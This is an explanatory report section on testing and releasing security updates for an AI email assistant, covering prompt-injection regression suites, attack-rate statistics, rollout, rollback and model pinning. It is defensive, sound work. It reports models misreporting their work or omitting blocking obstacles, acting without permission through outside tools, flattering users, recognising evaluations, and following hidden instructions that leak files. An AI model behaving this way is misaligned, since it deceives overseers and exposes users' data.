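The maker should keep every attack that has worked on the product, starting with the researcher's email. Each entry needs the attack's text, the product version it worked on, the tools the model had at the time, and an exact definition of success. To test for file theft, engineers can put a harmless marked document in a test account and have code check whether any of its contents leave. This avoids arguments about whether an ambiguous reply counts as a success. OpenAI has applied the same idea to a whole incident, testing its safeguards against it retrospectively.

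Old attacks alone are too easy a test, because a filter or model may have learned their exact wording. The test suite therefore also needs close variants of each attack, such as versions that are rephrased, translated, or moved from the email's body to an attachment. A suite without variants would have missed the weakness of the text-matching rules in the rapid-response experiment.

The maker also needs adaptive attacks written for this update. Testers who didn't build the fix should see the new system prompt and know how the filter works, then have a fixed amount of time to get past them. They should spend the same amount of time on the old version. Otherwise the new version may look worse only because the testers spent longer attacking it.

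OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar range of tests. It separately covers static jailbreak tests, tests that run over several turns of conversation, and prompt injection. OpenAI also measured false statements in cases that users had flagged. A product maker could do something similar with little effort by adding every customer complaint to its usefulness tests.

The test suite should measure usefulness as well as security, because security fixes can make a model less useful. A model that refuses to read any email would resist every instruction hidden in one, but it couldn't help users with their email. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found trade-offs between security measures and performance in a pedestrian-detection system.

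Published benchmarks aren't enough to test an updated model before release. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers of GPT-6.2 encountered unproductive loops, tasks that ended too soon and confusing responses, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI thinks some reviewers missed last-minute improvements. If so, their complaints were partly about a version that customers never received.

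A company can also make the reverse mistake of testing one version and then releasing a slightly different one. Booth and colleagues recommend that suppliers provide cryptographic hashes (short codes calculated from a file) or digital signatures for models. If the company downloaded the model, it can compare hashes to confirm that it is releasing the file it tested. If it rents the model, it can record the exact version name, but it still depends on the supplier not to change the model unannounced.

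### How a fixed suite goes stale

A test suite becomes less informative over time if it isn't updated, because attackers invent new techniques and the product gains tools that the old tests don't cover. For example, if the email assistant gains access to a calendar, tests that check only outgoing mail can all pass while the assistant leaks files through calendar invitations.

Booth and colleagues recommend adding attack examples to both training and testing data, with controls on how each is used. Without those controls, a model trained on the test attacks may pass without having become much harder to fool. The maker should therefore give the supplier some examples and keep others back for testing. It also has a security reason to restrict access to the test suite, which is in effect a collection of working attacks on its own product.

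An old test suite can be misleading. In the Gemini tests in the previous section, attacks adapted to the retrained model succeeded more than twice as often as the older attacks.

A test suite becomes less reliable when engineers keep testing new versions of a model until one passes, even if they never train on the tests. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 1 per cent. A version with that weakness has about a 5 per cent chance of resisting all 300 attempts in a test. If engineers test ten slightly different versions, all equally weak, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. They could reduce this risk by keeping a reserve set of attacks for the final candidate and replacing it after use.

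The tests themselves may contain errors. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, after finding a misconfiguration. Rerunning the old model alongside the new one can help catch such errors, because a sudden change in the old model's score probably means that the test has changed. If another model grades the replies, the maker should use the same version of it for both models, since changing the grader also changes the test.

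### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the maker runs 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true attack success rate could still be above zero. To find the highest plausible rate, set the chance of seeing no successes at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.01.

After about 300 clean attempts, the maker can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean attempts, so showing a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

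Whether 1 per cent is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63. If an attacker can send 10,000 emails, keeping the overall chance of success below 5 per cent requires a rate of about 5 in a million. To demonstrate that rate, the maker would need nearly 600,000 test attempts with no successes.

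These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If the 300 attempts consist of 30 different emails sent ten times each, and each email either always works or never works, the repeats add no information. If all 30 emails fail, the success rate can only be put below about 10 per cent. Trying 300 different emails once each gives a better estimate across many attacks than trying a few emails many times. Repeats are still useful for measuring how reliably one particular attack works.

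This arithmetic covers only attacks like those in the test. The 300 emails are a sample of the attacks the maker thought to try, and a real attacker will look for others.

Comparing two versions usually takes more attempts than checking one. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the old and new attack success rates, the number of attempts needed on each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

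The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the versions are really the same. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Halving an attack success rate becomes much harder to detect as the rate gets lower:

| Old rate | New rate | Attempts needed on each version |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.5% | About 275 |
| 4% | 2% | About 1,140 |
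| 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | About 47,000 |

Small tests are particularly dangerous when a company hopes to find that nothing has got worse. The maker measured the researcher's attack with 40 attempts. If it ran 40 on each version and the update had doubled the attack's success rate from 15 to 30 per cent, a standard significance test would miss the change about six times in ten. A report of "no significant difference" would be accurate, but it would provide almost no evidence that the update had not made the model more vulnerable.

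A better approach is to decide in advance how much worse the new model may be, then require evidence that it stays within that margin. Suppose the old model follows hidden instructions in 48 of 1,200 varied attacks, or 4 per cent, and the maker will accept an increase of up to 2 percentage points. If the new model does so 54 times, the measured increase is half a point, and the maker can be 95 per cent confident that the true increase is below about 1.9 points, so the model passes. If it does so 60 times, the measured increase is only 1 point, but the upper limit is about 2.4 points, so the model doesn't pass.

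Large test suites also produce false alarms. If the maker compares results for 200 old attacks separately, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly appearing worse, about 10 will look like regressions even if nothing has changed. It makes sense to rerun those attacks many more times before concluding that the model has got worse.

### Two OpenAI models that got worse in some respects

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release after internal tests. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it would continue without asking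 permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision to shelve the model on 28 September, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, notes that the Journal did not identify the two evaluations on which the model did worse. Without the evaluations' names or scores, outsiders can't tell whether the regression was large or OpenAI's bar was high.

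In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

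These cases show that a newer, more capable model can be worse than its predecessor in specific ways, and that a company can find this out before release by comparing the two. Neither is evidence that an update made a model easier to attack, because these were alignment tests, which measured whether the models did what people wanted when nobody was attacking them. Measuring what an attacker can achieve requires a security test.

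In the GPT-6.2 case, the added instructions are in Codex, not in the model's weights. A company that uses the same model in its own product should not assume that it gets the same protection, and may have to write and test similar instructions itself. In the email assistant, the equivalent failure would be a confident reply about a contract it had been unable to open.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results may not predict how it will behave for customers. Test emails should therefore look as much like real correspondence as possible, and some should be dull messages with nothing wrong in them.

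### The email assistant's release criteria

The maker should write its pass criteria before anyone sees the test results, when it is less tempted to excuse a failure. Booth and colleagues recommend defining criteria for security checks and suggest human approval for cases beyond a risk-based threshold. For a model update, the person who approves the release should not be the engineer who built the fix.

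The update contains the new permission limits, a warning in the system prompt, a filter that disables tools when an email looks suspicious, and the supplier's retrained model. The numbers below are reasonable for this product but are not an industry standard.

| Check | Test | Pass | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Replace the model with a program that always obeys the attacker; try every way out, including mail, calendar, links and images | No confidential file leaves without approval | Stop the release |
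| Whole product | Send 300 different attack emails, including variants of the researcher's, to the complete assistant | No confidential file leaves without approval | Stop the release and find the gap |
| Model's resistance | Run the same 1,200 varied attacks on the old and new models, with the permission limits switched off in a test system | 95 per cent confidence that the attack success rate has risen by less than 2 percentage points | Keep the old model |
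| Past attacks | Run each one 20 times on both models; rerun any that look worse 300 times | No confirmed regression that the other defences fail to contain | Keep the old model or add a defence, then retest |
| Adaptive attacks | Give two independent testers three days on each version | No route past the permission limits; no new attack that works much more often on the new version | Fix the gap and add the attack to the suite |
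| Ordinary work | Run 1,000 tasks on both models, and run the old model twice | Negative flips no more than 1 percentage point above the background level; no serious new errors, such as replying to the wrong person | Keep the old model |
| Reporting obstacles | Give both models 300 tasks with a missing or unreadable file | 95 per cent confidence that omissions have risen by less than 5 percentage points | Change the instructions and retest |
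| False alarms | Run the filter on 10,000 varied harmless emails | No more than 4 flagged | Adjust the filter and retest |
| Version | Compare the tested and released versions | Exact match | Repeat the tests on the version to be released |

The strictest criteria apply to the permission limits because code can enforce them every time. Requiring the model alone to block all 300 attempted attacks would be a mistake, because the maker might reject a real improvement. A model with a true attack success rate of 0.5 per cent, far better than the 15 per cent measured for the researcher's attack, would fail that test 78 per cent of the time.

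The 2-point margin is more debatable. It allows the new model to be slightly worse at resisting attacks, which seems acceptable only because the permission limits protect the files whatever the model does. A maker without such limits should demand a much lower attack success rate or leave automatic sending switched off. It should also track the rate over several updates, because five successive 1-point increases could each fall within the margin.

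If the filter raises no more than 4 false alarms in 10,000 emails, the maker has good evidence that the true rate is below 0.1 per cent for mail like that in the test. At a true rate of 0.1 per cent, the filter would flag 10 emails on average, and it would flag 4 or fewer only about 3 per cent of the time. Businesses with unusual correspondence might still see more false alarms, so a staged release would be a sensible further check.

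The maker should test the new code with both the old model and the retrained one. If the retrained model fails on ordinary work, the maker can ship the new permission limits with the old model while the supplier tries again. The assistant would still follow some hidden instructions, but customers would not have to wait for another round of training before their files were safe.

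## Scheduling releases, emergency fixes and rollback

Once an update passes its tests, the email assistant's maker has to decide when to release it. An immediate release protects customers sooner than waiting for a regular release day, but it gives them less time to prepare and usually means less testing.

### Why software makers have patch days

Microsoft moved to a monthly patch day in October 2003. Before that, administrators had to handle patches as they appeared, which made it hard to plan tests, restarts and staff time. With a known date, a customer can reserve a test system and test twenty patches together instead of running the same tests twenty times. Releasing on a Tuesday also leaves most of the working week to deal with anything that breaks.

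Attackers also know the release date, and they can find the flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch. In the case of the overlong file name, they would see a new length check and could then attack any computer that doesn't have it yet. Security staff nicknamed the day after Microsoft's release "Exploit Wednesday".

This problem is harder for Chrome because its source code is public. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) explains that attackers can study a fix as soon as engineers add it to the main code, typically weeks before that code reaches most users. Google therefore copies fixes for serious flaws straight into the version people are already using.

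An update to a hosted product such as the email assistant reveals less, since attackers can't download the code. They can still notice that a trick has stopped working and try it on a competitor's assistant. If a supplier releases new weights for download, an attacker can run the old and new models side by side and look for prompts that work only on the old one. That takes more effort than finding a length check.

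### How schedules changed in 2026

Microsoft still releases patches on its usual monthly date, but the releases have become much larger. Krebs on Security (2026) reported at least 118 fixes in May. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, counted 1,093 in November, after more than 1,400 in October. Those two months account for about half of the year's total of more than 5,100. A year earlier, Microsoft was averaging around 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix the larger number of flaws. Attackers were already exploiting only one of the November flaws, so most of the extra patches were not emergencies.

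In *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday*, published in May 2026, Microsoft told customers to expect more emergency updates between patch days and warned that people can now study patches faster. Microsoft had not changed its criteria for deciding when a flaw needs a fix, so a lower threshold doesn't explain the growth up to that point.

Oracle, whose databases many large companies run, used to release security fixes every quarter. On 28 May 2026 it began issuing critical fixes monthly, in smaller packages. The quarterly releases continue and include all the monthly fixes. Oracle notes that customers who run its software themselves still have to plan, test and install each update, while its cloud services receive fixes continuously.

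Google is moving Chrome to a new version every two weeks, with weekly security updates, and in July it was piloting two security updates a week. *Ubuntu speeds up kernel security updates as AI finds more CVEs* (Sneddon, 2026) reported in September that Canonical was moving to near-weekly security updates for the kernel, the core of its Ubuntu operating system.

| Software | Regular security releases in late 2026 | What changed |
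|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's installed software | Monthly | Same date, far more fixes, more emergency updates expected |
| Oracle's installed software | Monthly for critical fixes, quarterly for the rest | Critical fixes no longer wait for the quarter |
| Chrome | Weekly | Trial of two a week |
| Ubuntu's kernel | Nearly weekly | More frequent updates |

Most people let Chrome update itself without testing new versions, but a company that depends on an old web application may need to check each one. TechRepublic's *Google Tests Twice-Weekly Chrome Security Updates as AI Finds More Vulnerabilities* predicts that twice-weekly updates will make some IT departments rethink their policies. Google offers a slower channel for organisations that have to vet changes.

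### How much time a faster schedule saves

Suppose a company releases updates every *C* days. A fix that is ready *t* days after the last release waits *C* − *t* days for the next one. If fixes arrive evenly through the cycle, the average wait is *C*/2. With *T* days of testing as well, the average delay is

*T* + *C*/2.

A 30-day cycle therefore adds 15 days on average, and a 7-day cycle adds 3.5. With 10 days of testing, the totals are 25 and 13.5 days.

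| Days between releases | Average wait for a release | Total with 10 days of testing | Testing's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 45 days | 55 days | 18% |
| 30 | 15 days | 25 days | 40% |
| 14 | 7 days | 17 days | 59% |
| 7 | 3.5 days | 13.5 days | 74% |
| 3.5 | 1.75 days | 11.75 days | 85% |

Moving from monthly to weekly releases saves 11.5 days, but moving from weekly to twice weekly saves less than two. Cutting testing from 10 days to 5 would save five, so a company that already releases every week should usually shorten its testing next.

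Ten days of testing a fix by the customer are probably more dangerous than ten days by the maker. While the maker tests the fix in private, only people who have found the flaw independently can exploit it, but once the maker publishes the fix, anyone can learn about the flaw from it. This is a good reason for makers to test thoroughly and publish their results, so that customers feel able to install updates sooner. The private period is less safe than it used to be, though, because an attacker using AI may find the same flaw before the fix is out.

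Frequent releases create more work for customers who test every one. If releases are weekly and each takes 10 days to test, a customer would need 520 days of testing a year and would always have at least one release under test. Few customers could sustain this without automating most of the testing.

Google says assessing a Chrome flaw, then writing, testing and releasing the fix, takes one to two days, but the fix does nothing until the browser restarts. Since version 150, Chrome on a Mac has restarted itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google is also developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs. Users of a hosted email assistant don't have to restart anything because the maker updates its own servers.

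### A schedule for each part of an AI product

Releasing every part of a product on the same day makes little sense when the parts need such different amounts of testing. The schedule below would suit the email assistant.

| Part | Regular release | Main tests | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code and libraries | Weekly | Automated tests of the whole product | Release within hours |
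| Tool permissions | Tighten at any time; loosen only in a weekly release | Attempts to get a confidential file out | Tighten within hours |
| Filters | Weekly | Past attacks and false alarms | Release within about a day |
| System prompt | Every two weeks | Ordinary work and attacks | Change within hours, as a stopgap |
| Weights | Every few months, when the supplier offers a new model | All the release criteria | Protect customers by changing the other parts |

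Changes that tighten permissions ship faster than changes that loosen them, because a limit that is too loose can expose customers' files, and nobody can undo that. A limit that is too tight annoys customers only until somebody relaxes it.

Even a small edit to the system prompt needs testing, so the prompt is on a slower schedule than its length might suggest. Collecting the edits and testing them together every two weeks has few drawbacks. New weights need the most testing, and rushing them out in an emergency would risk causing a second problem.

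Where possible, the maker should change one part at a time. If a new filter and a new model are released together and replies get worse, engineers have to work out which one caused the problem.

An emergency release is justified when customers could suffer serious harm before the next regular one. For the email assistant, any of these conditions should be enough:

- someone is already using the attack
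- the details are public and the attack is easy to repeat
- an outsider with no account can take confidential data without the user doing anything
- a recent update is causing serious harm

The researcher's report meets the third condition. An emergency change should still pass a short set of tests on the part it affects, and the remaining tests can follow within a few days. If emergency releases become frequent, the maker should shorten its regular cycle so that customers don't lose the advance notice a schedule is meant to provide.

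### Releasing to a few customers first

Tests can't reproduce everything customers do, so the developer should release most updates to a small group of customers first and watch for problems. The hard part is deciding how long to wait before releasing each one to more customers.

Suppose, as before, that customers receive 10 million messages a day and that 1 in 100 leads the assistant to send something. An update that reaches 1 per cent of customers will affect about 1,000 outgoing messages a day. If the updated assistant sends 1 in 1,000 of these to the wrong person, the chance of at least one such error is 63 per cent on the first day and 95 per cent within three days.

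Someone also has to notice the error and report it. If users report only one such error in ten, the maker would need about 30 days at this stage for the same chance of hearing of one. Expanding the release to 10 per cent of customers would cut the wait to three days, but the fault would affect more people. Automatic checks are a better option. The maker can count messages to unfamiliar addresses, file searches per task and drafts that users reject, then compare these with the figures for customers still on the old version. Comparing both groups on the same days helps the maker avoid mistaking higher counts on a busy day for a fault.

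Releasing a security fix in stages delays protection. If the fix goes to 1 per cent of customers on the first day, 10 per cent on the second, 50 per cent on the third and everyone on the fourth, the average customer waits an extra 2.4 days. That delay is reasonable for a new model but too long for an urgent permission limit, which might spend only an hour with the first group before going to more customers. myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026) similarly recommends tightening the schedule for these release groups and containing systems that a company can't patch quickly enough.

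### Going back to an earlier version

OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025. It finished releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model on Friday 25 April, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI said its automated tests and small trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began returning users to the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

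The company limited the harm by changing the part of the product it could update fastest while it replaced the slowest part. The case also shows that the usefulness of a staged release depends on what the maker measures. If users in a trial like being flattered, their ratings will make the update look like an improvement.

Rollback worked for OpenAI because the earlier model didn't have the problem. With a security update, the earlier version may be the vulnerable one. If the email assistant's new model resists hidden instructions but keeps losing attachments, returning to the old model would fix the attachment problem but restore the vulnerability. Customers could then be worse off than before the update, because attackers may have learned from its release that the old model had a weakness worth looking for.

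Developers of ordinary software can sometimes avoid this choice. TechSpective (2026) describes a Windows feature called Known Issue Rollback, which reverses one troublesome change and leaves the rest of an update in place. Nobody can do that with a model's weights, but an AI developer can come close by keeping protections outside the model. If the permission limits are in the application code, the developer can go back to the old model and keep the limits.

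Before each release, the maker should therefore choose an earlier version to return to, run the past attacks against it, and write down which protections have to stay on. The earlier version should also pass a quick test with the current code and prompt, because a prompt written for the new model may work poorly with the old one. The product should reject versions that the maker has withdrawn for security reasons, because an attacker who gains some control of the update process could otherwise reinstall one.

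Rollback affects only what the product does afterwards. It can't recall a sent message or a stolen file, so after a security failure the maker still has to find out what the faulty version did and tell affected customers.

### Stopping the product

If no earlier version is safe, the maker may have to switch off a feature or the whole assistant. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of the company deciding to intervene. The system, also called Control Room, tracks all the jobs in which research models produce output, including training and evaluation. If the system fails, model output stops.

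The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the product. If the email assistant sends 100,000 messages a day, about 40 go out in that time. If staff take an hour to notice an attack and agree to act, more than 4,000 go out before the 35 seconds even begin. Most product makers would gain more from better alarms, and from letting the engineer on duty stop the product without a manager's permission, than from a faster switch.

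OpenAI's choice to stop output when the control system fails is sensible for research on powerful models, where an interruption mostly delays the company's work. But customers depend on a commercial product, so the email assistant could apply the same rule only to sending. If the code that checks permissions stops responding, replies would wait as drafts, and users could still read and search their mail.

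The maker should be able to turn off automatic sending, file searches and the whole assistant separately, for one customer or for all. It should practise doing this, because an untested switch may not work.

### Temporary shields

Some of the delay comes from writing and testing a proper fix. In the meantime, a temporary mitigation can block the attack. Canonical's *Beyond Mythos* lists several options for Ubuntu, including profiles that restrict what a vulnerable program can do and configuration changes that customers can make before a patch exists.

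OpenAI and the networking company Cisco released Shirudo, an open-source tool for making such shields on Linux, on 23 November 2026. It uses eBPF, which runs small, restricted programs inside the Linux kernel without a restart. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026), an AI agent takes a newly reported vulnerability, reproduces the attack, and writes a shield for the specific behaviour that the attack depends on. The agent then checks that the shield stops the attack and that the service still runs. Staff can see what the shield would block before they turn on blocking. Once an operator approves the shield, each machine fetches it and verifies its digital signature before loading it. The shield is retired when the real patch arrives.

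OpenAI reports that, in a controlled test, a shield written by its coding agent blocked an attempt to exploit a flaw called Java4Shell in a running search service without a restart. One blocked attempt on one service shows that the method can work, but not how often shields fail or block legitimate requests. Frontier's *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo to Govern the Patch Gap at Runtime* (2026) describes the tool as pre-release software, and Bisi (2026), in *Shirudo*, calls its system requirements the practical drawback.

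A shield leaves the flaw in place, and an attacker may reach it by a route that the agent didn't reproduce. A customer who feels protected may also put off installing the patch. Because shields run in the kernel, a bad one could disrupt everything on the machine, which is why the signature and human approval matter.

Shirudo could help the email assistant's maker if someone found a buffer overrun in the library that opens attachments. It would be little use against prompt injection, because the kernel can't easily distinguish an email containing stolen payroll data from any other outgoing message. Holding mail for the user's approval does the same job as a shield, but in the application code, which has access to the recipient's address and the list of files the assistant opened.

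### Fixes written by AI

AI can also shorten the time needed to write the permanent fix. At the CVE Program's July forum, Chris Nims of the US bank Capital One said that about 80 per cent of the bank's AI-written fixes needed no human changes. People still reviewed all of them. Nims argued that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it, and that frequent releases get fixes to customers quickly.

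That saves a lot of work, but the figure measures how often reviewers left a fix unchanged, not how often the fix was right. A company that released 100 such fixes without review would ship about 20 that its engineers would have changed, and it couldn't tell in advance which ones. Ken Williams of the software company Broadcom warned the forum that AI can identify a real vulnerability and still recommend a weak fix. For the overlong file name, a weak fix might check the length in one function but leave the same mistake in another.

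Google uses several AI agents on each Chrome flaw. One writes a few candidate fixes, another criticises them, and others write tests for the different systems Chrome runs on. A developer then reviews the result. Google says the test-writing agents can save a developer weeks of work. AI now produces candidate fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities. Versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Part of that increase must come from AI finding more bugs. Google does not say how many candidate fixes its developers reject or how many fixes cause regressions.

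Writing fixes faster doesn't shorten the 13.5 days in the earlier calculation, because that period begins when the fix is ready. Tests written by AI could shorten it, and may be more valuable than fixes written by AI. Neither helps much when the fix means changing a model's weights. AI can generate examples for retraining the model, but reviewers have no short change to read, so the company has to rely on testing how the new model behaves.

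### The email assistant's timetable

The maker can now put its response to the researcher's report in order. Hour 0 is when the report arrives.

| Time | Action | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Acknowledge the report; stop the automatic deletion of old logs | If nobody responds within 30 minutes, alert a second engineer |
| Hour 1 | Send the hidden text to a test account 40 times | If it never works, ask the researcher for more detail and keep testing |
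| Hour 2 | Declare an emergency after 6 successes; tell the model supplier | If the person in charge is away, the engineer on duty decides |
| Hour 3 | Test the approval hold using a program that always obeys the attacker | If mail still gets out, switch off all sending |
| Hour 4 | Turn on the hold for staff and 1 per cent of customers | If it blocks other functions, repair it and leave sending off for this group |
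| Hour 5 | Turn on the hold for everyone; tell customers that all outgoing mail now needs approval | If the hold fails under the load, keep replies as drafts |
| Hour 8 | Block calendar invitations and outside links and images | If the block fails its tests, switch these features off |
| Hours 5 to 12 | Search the logs for earlier attacks | If there was one, start the legal reporting process and warn the customers affected |
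| Day 2 | Add a warning to the system prompt; start retraining the filter | If ordinary work suffers, remove the warning |
| Day 4 | Release the filter to 1 per cent of customers, then to everyone on day 7 | If false alarms rise, return to the old filter |
| Days 3 to 7 | Write code that keeps automatic replies away from company files | If it takes longer, leave the hold on |
| Days 8 to 12 | Test the new code with the old model | If any confidential file gets out, fix the code and start again |
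| Day 13 | Give the new code to 1 per cent of customers, then 10 per cent on day 16 and everyone on day 19 | If it misbehaves, return to the approval hold |
| Day 26 | Publish the CVE record; the researcher can publish too | If a customer is still unprotected, agree a new date |
| About day 45 | Receive the supplier's retrained model and begin 10 days of testing | If it fails, keep the old model and the new code |
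| Day 55 | Release the new model in the same three stages, finishing on day 61 | If it misbehaves, return to the old model and keep the new code |

The times are targets, and the supplier could easily take longer than 45 days. The slow steps matter less because the approval hold and the blocks on other routes protect confidential files from hour 8 onward, and customers keep the hold until they receive the new code. Customers in the last group wait until day 19 to get automatic replies back, but they are no less safe in the meantime.

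For the same reason, the maker can withdraw the new code without bringing back the vulnerability. It would return to the version with the approval hold, not the one the researcher attacked. At hour 5, it should delete the attacked version from the list of approved releases so that an engineer fixing another problem can't restore it by accident.

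## Updating products built on someone else's model

The email assistant's maker controls most of its timetable, but it could only guess that the supplier's retrained model would arrive around day 45. Where the model runs largely determines how much a product maker depends on its supplier.

A supplier that hosts a model can change or retire it, and the product maker can't inspect the weights to see what changed. If the product maker downloads the weights instead, they stay the same until it replaces them. The supplier can publish a safer version, but it can't recall copies of the old one and often doesn't know who has them.

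### Pinning a hosted model

Version pinning means fixing a product to one named version of a model so that the model does not change unannounced. The product's code specifies the version by name, which usually includes a date. If the code specifies a name ending in "latest" instead, the product may get a different model next month.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are now obsolete, but the study is still a good illustration of what a change of version can do to a product. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

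| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84% | 51% |
| Writing code that ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing any surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Answering sensitive questions it was supposed to refuse | 21% | 5% |
| Answering the same questions when asked with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |

The prime-number result attracted the most attention and the most criticism. The first version of the study tested only primes, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100 per cent. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy on this test had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the models were all guessing and differed only in which answer they favoured. They accepted that behaviour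 had changed but saw no evidence of lost capability.

The figures in the table come from a later version of the study, which added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4 still did much worse in June, when it called almost every number composite. Most of its advantage in March came from working through the problem step by step, as the prompt asked. Without that instruction it scored only 60 per cent in March, and in June it ignored the instruction. GPT-4 may therefore have kept the ability, and in an October talk Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out. That is a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't help a product whose prompts stay the same. It suggests that developers should try rewriting the prompt before rejecting a new version.

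OpenAI offered both the March and June versions through its API at the time, so a company that had pinned the March version could have kept its code generator working, but it would also have kept a model that answered 78 per cent of the jailbreak prompts. Moving to the June version was probably the better choice. It wrote better code, and a few lines of ordinary code could have removed the formatting marks it put around its output.

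Newer versions of a model aren't always much safer. GPT-3.5 answered every jailbreak prompt in March and 96 per cent of them in June, so a company would have gained little protection against jailbreaks from that update.

When a supplier offers a model hardened against a new attack, a product maker whose permission limits already contain the attack can keep running the old model while it tests the new one. If the product relies on the model's own resistance, the maker should switch off the risky feature during testing. It could also send only the riskiest work, such as reading mail from strangers, to the new model, although it would then have two models to test and maintain.

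### Changes behind an unchanged name

A model can change even when its pinned name stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that providers may alter a model for safety, to save money or because their servers have changed, often without telling anyone. For example, they can cut costs by serving a quantised version, which stores the weights less precisely. Providers can also change what surrounds the model, such as the system prompt. In three incidents in 2025, rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X.

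*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how often hosted models seem to change. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and some providers share the logarithms of these probabilities. These values shift when the model's weights change even slightly, so requesting a single token at regular intervals can reveal a change that nobody would notice from reading replies.

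The researchers checked 189 endpoints (the addresses where providers offer particular models) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, about 15 per cent of those checked. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they couldn't share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download. When a company rents such a model from a host, the host decides what to run, so the model can change even though the company might reasonably expect it to stay the same. The count doesn't show that hosts change these models more often than private ones, because the method works only where a provider reveals the probabilities. The method also can't distinguish a harmless server upgrade from a change that makes the model easier to attack.

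The researchers put the cost of this kind of check at $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* offers a method that doesn't need the probabilities and tests it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

A product maker that checks every day also has to avoid frequent false alarms. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a daily test would raise about 18 a year even if nothing changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that sends the same ordinary prompts repeatedly and accumulates the evidence in a running score. As long as the model is unchanged, the expected value of such a score stays at or below 1, and the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the checks continue.

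The email assistant's maker could run such a check daily. After an alarm, it could rerun its tests of past attacks and ordinary work. An alarm alone is not enough reason to withdraw the product.

### When the supplier retires a model

Pinning works only while the supplier keeps the version running. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get only two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. DigitalOcean, which hosts other companies' models, gives 14 days' notice by default, though it may adjust this for models from suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

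Companies sometimes give only the minimum notice before retiring a model. Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which seems shorter than its own policy allows. An October thread about that shutdown on the OpenAI Developer Community forum has the phrase "without required notice" in its title.

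The same model can also have different retirement dates on different services. OpenAI (2026) told ChatGPT users on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from the app on 13 February, while leaving it available to developers. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate. A product maker needs to check the dates set by the company it rents the model from.

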